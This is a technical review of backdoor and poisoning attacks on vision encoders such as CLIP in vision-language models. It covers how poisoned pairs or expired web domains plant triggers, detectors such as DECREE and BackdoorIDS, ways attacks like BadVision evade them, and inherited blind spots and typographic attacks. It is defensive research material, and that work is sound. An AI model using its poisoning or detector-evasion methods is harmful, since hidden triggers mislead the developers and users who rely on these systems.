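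A product with a clean encoder can still have a backdoor in another component. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes one in the language model, and *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in the projector.

### Poisoning the data an encoder learns from

Because CLIP learns by matching images with captions, someone who can add pairs to the training data can teach it a false association. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested two versions of this attack on CLIP models they trained from scratch.

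In the first, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen image. The attacker adds poisoned pairs that match this image with captions about something else, such as basketball. The captions have to vary, because training could otherwise fit a false pair by moving the caption's vector instead of the image's. With three such pairs in a dataset of 3 million, 40% of the trained models gave the chosen image the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels.

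The second version plants a true backdoor by pairing many different images, all with the same small patch, with captions about the attacker's class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, a patch covering less than 1% of the image produced the attacker's label about half the time.

Whether these numbers hold for the much larger datasets used to train real encoders depends on which matters more, the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, but 75 became less effective once the dataset passed a million. If the share matters more, a dataset of 400 million would need about 40,000 poisoned pairs.

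An attacker can get poisoned images into a public dataset for little money by buying expired web domains. LAION-400M, a training set of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of captions and web addresses, and each developer who uses it downloads the images separately. Some of the domains on the list have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60 a year. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

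An attacker of this kind can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that matters by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, whose captions already suited the attack. The model then misread a chosen photograph 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless image succeeded more than 90% of the time. The share of images replaced is close to the 0.0001% in the 2021 experiment, so the single-image attack seems to scale. This test didn't include a trigger.

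Publishing a hash of every image with the list defends against the expired-domain problem, because downloaders can then reject any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets added hashes after they warned the maintainers. Three newer datasets still appeared without hashes. OpenAI hasn't released the training data for its own CLIP, so an outsider couldn't have worked from a published list, but could still have posted images in the hope that OpenAI would collect them.

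### Poisoning studies since 2025

Most of the early results came from an older type of encoder, the convolutional ResNet-50, but LVLMs mainly use vision transformers. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found transformers harder to poison with some triggers. A small patch worked on every image with ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and on 99.8% of images with the transformer ViT-B/16 at a rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, a trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded 84% of the time on ResNet-50 and 12% on the transformer, and a colour filter succeeded 79% and 41% of the time. One trigger, a faint picture blended over the whole image, worked better on the transformer (96%, compared with 76%). Poisoning a single chosen image worked every time on both.

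All of these encoders were weak, classifying only 6% to 17% of ordinary test images correctly. They learned from about 2.3 million pairs, and the exact rates may not carry over to the encoders in products. Training one takes about 100 GPU-hours even at this scale, which is why nobody repeats the experiment many times on 400 million pairs.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisons captions instead of images. Rewriting captions to read naturally and fit the attacker's class made CLIP misread a chosen image in up to 95.8% of cases. The paper also describes backdoors triggered by words or sentences, with success rates of up to 98.7%. These text triggers threaten image-search products that use CLIP's text encoder, but they shouldn't affect LLaVA, which doesn't use that encoder.

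*BadCLIP++* (2026) reports nearly perfect attack success on five architectures and against nineteen defences, with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the 2021 experiment. The method also constrains how the model's weights change during training, so the result seems more relevant to attacks by a dishonest provider than to attacks by someone who can only post images.

### Whether poisoning can mislead an LVLM

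The poisoning results above mostly concern labels and image search. For LVLMs, the main evidence is a small test by Liu and Zhang in which poisoning, by contrast, had little effect. They applied two poisoning attacks, one of them from Carlini and Terzis, to two CLIP vision transformers and measured how closely the output for triggered images resembled the output for a chosen target image. Cosine similarity rose by at most 0.033, from 0.232 to 0.265. BadVision raised the same measure from 0.286 to 0.850 on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

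Liu and Zhang argue that a caption contains much less information than a picture, so an encoder can't learn all the details of a target image by matching it to captions. They also point out that a poisoner can link the trigger to a concept but can't control exactly which output the encoder produces for it.

This is good evidence that poisoning can't make an LVLM describe a scene of the attacker's choice in detail, but weaker evidence that LVLMs are safe from poisoning, because the test stopped at the encoder's output and produced no captions. Similarity to one target image may also be the wrong thing to measure. When Carlini and Terzis compared triggered images with each other, their average similarity was 0.78, whereas ordinary images scored about 0.1. The poisoned encoder had given the triggered images similar embeddings, but not ones close to any image the attacker had picked. An LVLM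 built on it might describe all of them in much the same wrong way, which would be a serious fault in a moderation filter even if nobody could choose the wording. Building an LVLM on a poisoned encoder and reading its captions would settle this.

Simpler products also differ in how they respond to a poisoned encoder. Carlini and Terzis built two classifiers from each poisoned encoder, one that compared images with captions and one trained on the encoder's output. When the single-image attack fooled one classifier, it also fooled the other. After the backdoor attack, the caption-based classifier could be vulnerable when the trained one was not, and Carlini and Terzis did not determine why. A tester therefore can't assume that two products with the same poisoned encoder will both respond to the trigger.

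### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

Ordinary retraining may leave a backdoor almost intact. Liu and Zhang retrained their altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs, and the backdoor still succeeded 94% of the time. The similarity between triggered images and the target fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. *BadCLIP++* gives a mathematical argument that, for a backdoor built by its method, clean retraining and the backdoor's objective push the weights in similar directions, so retraining tends not to undo the backdoor.

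However, 30,000 images is a weak test, because developers who unfreeze an LVLM's encoder may use far more. The 94% figure applies best to a small team that adapts a downloaded encoder to its own photographs. It isn't enough to predict what happens when developers train every part of a large LVLM for a long time.

Retraining works much better when its purpose is to remove a backdoor, though the result depends on the trigger. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) poisoned CLIP models and then tried to clean them. An earlier method, CleanCLIP, retrains the model on clean pairs and heavily distorted copies of them. It cut the attack success rate from 99% to 14% when the trigger was a standard noise patch, but only from nearly 100% to 62% when the patch had a different pattern. Singh and colleagues think this is because the distortions happen to resemble some triggers and not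 others.

Their own method doesn't require guessing the trigger. It pushes the encoder's outputs away from those of the poisoned model, up to a set distance, while ordinary CLIP training on clean pairs restores performance. After this treatment, the noise patch attack succeeded 6% of the time. An attack triggered by overlaid text succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 42% after CleanCLIP.

Cleaning with either method lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 57% to 53%. The cleaning set had 250,000 pairs, far fewer than the original training data, and Singh and colleagues found that computer-generated pairs could be used instead. A developer with a finished LVLM would probably also have to retrain the projector, because it was trained on encoder outputs that cleaning deliberately changes.

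A developer who can reconstruct the trigger can counter a backdoor more easily. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), brief retraining on images with a reconstructed trigger and their correct labels cut attack success rates below 10% and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The models tested were versions of CLIP adapted by prompt tuning, which usually leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so the result may not extend to a backdoor inside the encoder.

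### Cases outside research

None of the studies in this section reports a deliberately backdoored encoder in a real product. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million pairs, they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. The search covered data up to August 2022 and a single method of poisoning, so it provides little evidence about later years. It also couldn't have found an encoder that someone had altered and republished.

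The nearest thing to a real case appears to be an accident. Huang and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for outliers and found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than the share Carlini and Terzis needed for a deliberate backdoor. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a CLIP model they had trained on this data. When they added it to other photographs, it succeeded 92% of the time. They did the same with OpenCLIP's public ResNet-50 model, which was trained on a larger, related dataset, and the trigger succeeded 99% of the time.

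The repeated cake pictures in the data and the cake-like pattern that the search recovered make it plausible that the pictures created a backdoor. The success rates alone don't prove this, because a search for a trigger can also find universal patterns that fool an untampered encoder. If the pictures did create a backdoor, a public encoder acquired a working one without an attacker. None of the fifteen products listed earlier is known to use that encoder.

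## Checking a downloaded encoder for backdoors

A developer can check an encoder's origin in minutes, run a longer test that searches its weights for a trigger, and screen every image users send while the product runs. It makes sense to do these from quickest to slowest, because the quicker checks rule out some attacks completely.

### Source, hash and signature

The first step is to download the encoder directly from its developer. The second is to compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

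A digital signature deals with that problem. The developer uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The check is reliable only if the public key really belongs to the developer, so the tester has to get it from a reliable source.

If repackaging has changed the file's hash, comparing its weights layer by layer with those in the developer's release can still show whether they differ.

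These checks show who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a valid signature is no evidence about the training data. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned images would still sign the encoder. The tester can ask what data the developer used and whether the developer checked each image against a published hash, but a hash check catches only images that changed after someone compiled the list of hashes. To look for backdoors these checks would miss, the tester has to examine the encoder itself.

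### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Scanning a finished application can miss a backdoor inherited from its encoder. Older scanners for classifiers, such as Neural Cleanse, take each label in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes every image into it. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on an encoder with a planted backdoor, whose target was a picture of the digit one. The digit classifier had an anomaly score of 2.18, above the alarm level of 2. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49, because neither has a label that matches the target. A developer who scanned only the traffic-sign classifier would have cleared an encoder that was unsafe for others to use. LVLMs and classifiers that compare images with captions have no fixed set of labels to scan.

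Feng and colleagues therefore built DECREE, which examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. It exploits a side effect of most backdoors: the encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same output. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between the outputs for 1,024 assorted images was 0.24, and adding the trigger raised it to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

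DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for one. It starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, and stamps them on each image x in a batch:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t.

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern t replaces the image there. DECREE encodes the stamped images and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings. It then repeatedly adjusts m and t to minimize the total of m while keeping the average similarity above a set level. The score is the final total divided by the largest possible total. DECREE flags the encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1, which means that a small pattern is enough to give the stamped images similar embeddings. On a 224 × 224 image, a score of 0.1 is equivalent to fully replacing about 5,000 pixels, or a square 71 pixels on a side.

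DECREE, a backdoor detection method from Feng and colleagues, needs only the suspect encoder and a set of clean images. Training a detector on example models would take far more computing time. Feng and colleagues note that one such method needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, and that creating a single backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. They tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including versions of CLIP, and report high accuracy even without images from the original training data.

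The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on almost any image. It wouldn't find the simpler attack by Carlini and Terzis, which makes an encoder misclassify one chosen photograph, because that attack has no trigger.

### How an attacker gets past DECREE

Liu and Zhang designed BadVision to evade DECREE. When they used BadEncoder to backdoor CLIP and EVA encoders, both scored below 0.1, and DECREE detected them. With BadVision, the CLIP encoder scored 0.220 and the EVA encoder 0.498, so DECREE missed both. Raising the threshold wouldn't help with CLIP, because the clean encoder scored 0.223, almost the same as the backdoored one.

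BadVision achieves this by running a similar search while it retrains the encoder. It repeatedly looks for a faint pattern that would make all outputs alike, then trains the encoder to respond to that pattern as the clean encoder would. The real trigger keeps working, but someone searching without knowing the trigger finds nothing unusual. When Liu and Zhang left this step out and kept the optimized trigger, the CLIP encoder scored 0.051, which DECREE would have flagged. Evading detection also took more data. With between 500 and 3,000 images, they couldn't get both a strong backdoor and a passing score, but 5,000 images were enough.

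Their untargeted backdoor, which only spoils the description of a triggered image, also passed, with a score of 0.157. DECREE looks for similar outputs, but this attack deliberately scatters the outputs of triggered images. A score below 0.1 is therefore a good reason to investigate an encoder, but a higher score is weak evidence of safety if the attacker could have known about DECREE.

Developers who retrain the encoder may also miss a backdoor if they check only before retraining. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, planted backdoors that stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They first trained the encoder on both the backdoor and the task they expected the victim to have, then trained it to suppress the backdoor before release. In one test, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photographs. After the victim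 fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of the photographs that showed something else, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack tested.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six, including DECREE, either didn't reliably stop the attack or stopped it only by badly damaging the encoder's normal performance. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, worked only on CLIP models. The attacker has to guess the victim's type of task well enough to collect similar images, so a general-purpose encoder with this backdoor wouldn't endanger every product built on it. A product that keeps the encoder frozen should also be unaffected, since without retraining, nothing would activate the backdoor. Anyone who retrains the encoder should inspect the retrained version as well as the download.

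### Screening each image

Another approach is to look for triggers in the images that users send, without determining whether the encoder is backdoored. Huang and colleagues built BackdoorIDS, which does this using only the encoder and the image. It relies on their finding that when an image contains a trigger, a backdoored encoder's attention is nearly all on the trigger.

The software divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and blanks out the squares one at a time in random order, re-encoding the image each time. It stops when three-quarters of the squares are gone, because by then even a clean image has lost too much of its content. This produces a sequence of about 190 outputs.

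As more of the scene in an ordinary photograph disappears, the encoder's output changes gradually. If the photograph contains a trigger, the output hardly changes at first because it depends on the trigger rather than the scene. Once about half of the trigger is gone, the backdoor stops working and the output changes abruptly to reflect what is left of the scene.

To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the average cosine distance between the first five outputs and multiplies it by a scaling factor. It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, a standard method that groups nearby points. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the outputs form more than one cluster.

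Suppose the first five outputs for a triggered image are 0.0002 apart on average and the scaling factor is 50 (the distances are invented). The radius is then 0.01, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence in two. For a clean image whose first outputs are 0.004 apart, the radius is 0.2, which is larger than any gap in a gradual drift, so the sequence stays whole.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four attacks, with triggers on 5% of the images. Besides BadEncoder and BadVision, they used Drupe, which hides triggered outputs among ordinary ones, and BadCLIP, which was made for CLIP.

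| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 0.03 s |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.03 s |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 0.22 s |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 0.20 s |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L/14, in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.2 s |

The BadVision result matters most because DECREE missed that attack. DeDe, an older screening method that tries to reconstruct each image from its encoding, caught only 7% of BadVision's triggered images. The test included only 100 triggered images, though. The weaker result on Drupe overstates the risk, because the trigger failed to work on about half of the images that BackdoorIDS missed.

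The false alarms are a much bigger obstacle. A product that refused every flagged image would reject nearly a quarter of ordinary users' photographs. When Huang and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, LLaVA's captioning score fell from 85.3 to 68.7 CIDEr. The extra 3.2 seconds also increased LLaVA's running time by about a third.

Different settings can reduce the false alarms. With an 8 × 8 grid, BackdoorIDS wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean images in the BadCLIP test on ViT-B/32, down from 25.8%, and still caught 86.4% of triggered ones. That looks like a better trade-off for most products. Users also have to choose the scaling factor. Huang and colleagues used 5 for the small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, so the method needs slightly more prior knowledge than its description suggests.

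On the same CLIP encoder, BackdoorIDS could no longer recognize triggered images when JPEG compression fell below a quality setting of 40 out of 100. An attacker whose trigger still worked after that much compression could get past it. None of the attacks in the test was designed to evade BackdoorIDS. An attacker might train a backdoor whose effect fades gradually as parts of the image disappear, much as BadVision trained its encoder to resist DECREE's search.

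### Comparing the encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks a suspect encoder by comparing its outputs with those of other encoders. Separately trained encoders tend to represent ordinary images in similar ways. If the suspect encoder's output for a photograph of a dog matches its usual output for aeroplanes, while two trusted encoders give their usual outputs for dogs, the disagreement is evidence of tampering.

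Since the outputs of different encoders can't be compared directly, Chen and colleagues train a network to detect whether a set of outputs comes from the same image. It converts each encoder's output into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a 12-layer transformer updates each vector using the others. The network then averages the cosine similarity between the suspect encoder's vector and each of the others. The training data contains matched sets, in which all the outputs come from one image, and four times as many mismatched sets, in which some come from different images. The network learns to give matched sets a low score, called the energy, and mismatched sets a high one. Training takes five passes over part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and uses no triggered images. In use, a high energy marks an image as suspicious.

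Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how well this could work in principle. For an ideal energy function,

average energy of mismatched sets − average energy of matched sets ≥ I(S; R),

where S is the suspect encoder's output, R is the set of trusted outputs, and I(S; R) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The more the encoders have in common on ordinary images, the larger the guaranteed gap. But the proof concerns outputs paired at random. Applying it to backdoors assumes that a triggered image looks to the network like a random mismatch. That assumption is weakest when the real scene already resembles the attacker's target.

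The main experiments used two trusted encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. The energy separated triggered images from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.94 for seven backdoors in an encoder trained without captions, and 0.95 for two backdoors in CLIP. Chen and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, which a developer would need. As a rough guide, if the energies of clean and triggered images followed two bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.94 would catch about 71% of triggered images while flagging 5% of clean ones, or 45% while flagging 1%.

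A second version of the network needs no threshold because it corrects the suspect encoder's output, using the trusted encoders to estimate what that output should have been. This cut the average success rate of the seven backdoors from 99.2% to 3.4%. The share of triggered images that the classifier labelled correctly rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The correction also lowered the success rate of untargeted adversarial attacks, but they still succeeded 36% of the time.

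The defence requires a lot of computation. Every image has to pass through the trusted encoders as well as the suspect one. Going by its dimensions, the network's transformer has roughly 340 million weights, making it larger than the encoders it was protecting. Correction requires running it many times for each image. A developer who already has two trustworthy encoders may find it simpler to build the product on one of them. The defence makes more sense for a finished product whose encoder would be expensive to replace.

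It also hasn't been tested against BadVision, the attack that evaded DECREE. The tests covered nine other backdoors and used classifiers, not LVLMs. The trusted encoders' outputs should conflict with the false scene that BadVision produces, but this would need to be tested.

### When the witnesses are compromised too

The comparison is only useful if the trusted encoders don't share the fault. Chen and colleagues tested this with four trusted encoders (SigLIP 2, DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec), assuming an attacker who knew about the defence and could also corrupt those encoders. The attack never succeeded when all four were clean.

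| Trusted encoders corrupted | Attack success without SigLIP 2 among them | Attack success with SigLIP 2 among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 26% |
| Two | 0% to 0.5% | 46% to 78% |
| Three | 4% | 68% to 96% |
| All four | – | 100% |

Which encoders were corrupted mattered more than how many. Corrupting SigLIP 2 alone did more harm than corrupting the other three together, so the network evidently relied on it heavily. Adding more trusted encoders gives less protection if the network relies mostly on one of them.

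This experiment involved deliberate corruption, but poisoned training data could have a similar effect without anyone attacking the trusted encoders individually. For example, an attacker could pair a small patch with captions about aeroplanes in a web collection used to train the suspect encoder and both trusted ones. All three might then represent a dog image containing the patch as an aeroplane, and the network would find perfect agreement. The paper doesn't test this case, but it follows from the method, which can only detect differences between encoders.

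Trusted encoders should therefore come from different developers and datasets, and preferably from different training methods. DINOv2 is a good choice to use alongside CLIP because it was trained without captions, so it can't have learned a false link between an image and a caption. Attackers can also poison image-only training, but they would need a separate attack.

### How much an alarm means

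Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company tests 1,000 downloaded encoders, 5 of which have backdoors. Its detector catches 95% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. (These figures are invented, and the real share of backdoored encoders is unknown.) The expected number of alarms is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 4.75 + 49.75 = 54.5.

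The company gets about 55 alarms, of which about 5 are real, so each flagged encoder has roughly a 9% chance of having a backdoor. Rejecting all 55 encoders might be acceptable if good alternatives exist, but accusing their developers of planting backdoors would not be.

Passing the test is more informative. Of the 945 or so encoders that pass, an expected 0.25 have a backdoor, so passing lowers the chance that an encoder has one from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,800. But this holds only if the 95% detection rate applies to the attack used. If all five attackers used a method the detector always misses, as DECREE missed BadVision, the chance after passing would still be about 1 in 190.

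A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, running it on the 55 flagged encoders would leave about 7, of which between 4 and 5 would be backdoored. Two detectors that search for a small pattern would probably share many errors, so comparing the weights with those of the original release, where one exists, is a better second test.

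False alarms are a much bigger problem when screening images. At the rates BackdoorIDS achieved on LLaVA, a product that received a million images a day, 100 of them containing a trigger, would catch 97 of those and wrongly flag about 238,000 others, too many to review by hand. Such screening suits a product that handles few images, or one that can respond to an alarm with little extra work, for example by passing the image to a second model with a different encoder.

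### Backdoors outside the encoder

A product can contain a backdoor even if its encoder is clean. *ProjLens* (2026) reports that training only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B on poisoned data planted backdoors that succeeded on 82% to 98% of triggered inputs. *Under the Skin* shows that an attacker can use an altered image to activate a text-triggered backdoor in the language model, even though the vision encoder is untouched. Some model files also run code as they load, and that code can contain a backdoor that tests of the encoder's weights and outputs might miss.

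## Measuring inherited blind spots and social biases

An encoder can also have faults that involve no attacker. It may lose visual details, such as which way a dog is facing, or represent some groups of people less favourably than others. A product with the same fault may have inherited it, but the language model or later training could also be the cause. Three measurements help to distinguish these causes.

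The tester first looks for the fault in the encoder alone, by comparing its output vectors or by training a probe, a small classifier that reads them. The tester then gives the whole product the same test. Finally, the tester builds a second version of the product with a different encoder, keeping the language model, training data and training method the same. If the encoder and the product both have the fault and changing the encoder removes it, the product very probably inherited it. If the encoder passes the test but the product fails, the fault is in a later part of the product.

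Swapping the encoder gives the strongest evidence but takes the most compute, because a projector trained for one encoder doesn't work with another's vectors, so the tester has to retrain the later parts. One swap of LLaVA's encoder, described below, took about 18 hours on eight A100s. Probing the product at several points takes less compute. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares an LVLM's answers with the results of probes on the outputs of its encoder, projector and language model, which helps to locate where the LVLM loses a detail.

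### Image pairs that CLIP can't tell apart

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for ordinary photographs that differ visibly but get almost the same output from CLIP. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2. For each pair, they found the visual difference by eye and wrote a question about it, such as whether the dog is facing left or right.

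The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 image pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always gives both images the same answer scores zero. In late 2023, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 38.7%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would give them about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent.

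Tong and colleagues tested whether the LVLMs' errors followed CLIP's. They sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and colour, and had CLIP match images to short descriptions, with 15 pairs per pattern. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated at 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and at 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, another LVLM with a CLIP-type encoder.

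These correlations are weaker evidence of inheritance than they look. With only nine patterns, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Two Google products, Bard and Gemini, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, and Google hadn't said that either contained CLIP. Some patterns may simply be hard for every model. (GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31.)

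In the same study, replacing CLIP with DINOv2 in the original LLaVA raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 13.4% but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.8 to 68.5. MMVP favours DINOv2, because the researchers chose image pairs that DINOv2 could separate. Using both encoders avoided most of the loss in instruction following. In LLaVA-1.5 at 336-pixel resolution, adding DINOv2's tokens to CLIP's raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%.

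Changing the parts after the encoder helped even more. The original LLaVA scored 6.0% at 336 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Both used CLIP ViT-L/14, but LLaVA-1.5 had a better projector and more training data. The 6.0% score also suggests that the original often gave both images the same answer. Much of its failure on CLIP-blind pairs therefore had causes other than CLIP.

The MMVP scores are too old to describe current products, many of which use SigLIP or SigLIP 2. On the matching test for encoders, SigLIP-SO-400M scored 37.8%, compared with 19.3% for CLIP ViT-L/14 at the same resolution. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine patterns, colour and an object's condition. A tester should rerun MMVP on the current product and use the product's encoder to find new image pairs, since SigLIP 2 may distinguish pairs that CLIP cannot.

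### Details that the encoder keeps but the product doesn't use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found many failures that can't be attributed to the encoder. They studied large vision-language models that combined the Vicuna language model with one of four frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They tested each combined model on six visual tasks, repeated the tests with a blank image, and also solved the tasks using the encoder alone.

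In the matching tasks, for example, one image has a marked point, another has four candidates, and the model has to choose the candidate that corresponds to the marked point. To solve this with the encoder alone, without any training, the researchers compared the patch token at the marked point with those at the four candidates and picked the most similar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CLIP and DINOv2.

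| Task | CLIP alone | LVLM with CLIP | Same LVLM, blank image | DINOv2 alone | LVLM with DINOv2 | Same LVLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match the same point in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
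| Choose the nearer of two objects | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the image of a different 3D object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Every LVLM did worse than its own encoder, and often no better than when it was given a blank image. DINOv2 was much better than CLIP at matching points between two views (81.9% vs. 53.2%), yet the LVLM with DINOv2 scored slightly lower than the one with CLIP. A tester who had only the LVLM scores might have blamed the encoder for a weakness that a better encoder didn't fix. The comparison is less fair for judging distance, because the researchers trained an extra network on the encoder's output for that task.

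Fu and colleagues then traced the information through the LVLM by applying the encoder-only method to its internal vectors. The method still worked after the projector and through most of the language model. They also fine-tuned each part separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model generally helped most, and it also reduced the model's tendency to favour certain answer letters whatever the image showed.

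One limitation is that, according to the paper, only the projector had been trained to work with the images. LLaVA-1.5's language model is also trained, so it may use the encoder's output better. But the researchers found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model. In InternVL, the language model couldn't compensate on tasks where the encoder also did badly.

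More recently, Liu et al. (2026) found similar evidence in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training by masking images to highlight the regions that the models' own deep layers attended to. The models had evidently represented useful evidence that they weren't using. A language model can also sometimes make up for a weak encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues report this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, where they studied three CLIP-based LVLMs and blocked some of the attention that lets each part of an image draw on the others.

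These results are compatible with CLIP-blind pairs, because Tong and colleagues chose images whose differences CLIP mostly lost, while Fu and colleagues chose tasks that encoders could do. The same LVLM can have both kinds of fault, so a tester has to check for each separately.

### Misleading words in an image

If someone sticks a note saying "taxi" on a clock, CLIP may classify the clock as a taxi. It probably learned this in training, because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the image, such as a shop's name or the title on a book cover, and recognizing those words helps the encoder pick out the right caption. Few training images contain text that contradicts the object, so training does little to make the encoder favour the object when the two disagree.

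*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often written words mislead encoders, using 1,162 photographs of objects beside a handwritten note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%. As a control, the researchers covered the writing on each note. The 336-pixel CLIP encoder in LLaVA was right 99.2% of the time with the word covered and 33.9% with it visible, which means it chose the visible word about two times in three. Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points when the word was visible.

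Resistance to misleading words can be a sign of a weak encoder. Encoders trained on the smallest datasets lost almost no accuracy when the words were visible, probably because they had never learned to read, but they recognized only about 75% of the objects even without the words. Testers should therefore check an encoder's accuracy on ordinary images, and on images where reading is useful, before choosing it for its resistance.

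The LVLM results show how much depends on the components after the encoder. According to Westerhoff and colleagues, all the LLaVA models below use the same CLIP encoder.

| Product | Encoder | Correct with word covered | Correct with word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama-3 8B | CLIP | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | CLIP | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | CLIP | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | CLIP | 99.0% | 84.9% |
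| Gemma 3 4B | SigLIP | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | SigLIP | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | SigLIP | 97.4% | 81.7% |

The Gemma results are more informative than the LLaVA results because all three Gemma sizes use the same encoder weights. For LLaVA, a tester would have to compare the weights to rule out retraining. Separate SigLIP encoders of about the same size as Gemma's got 84% to 86% of the images right. The largest Gemma came close to that, but the two smaller ones did far worse, so most of their weakness probably arises after the encoder. Gemma 3 doesn't contain OpenAI's CLIP, although Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that weak encoders, particularly CLIP, cause the failures of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models.

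Larger language models generally did better, although the 12B Gemma scored below the 4B. GPT-4o answered correctly 96.8% of the time with the word visible, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 91.1% of the time. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference for any model tested.

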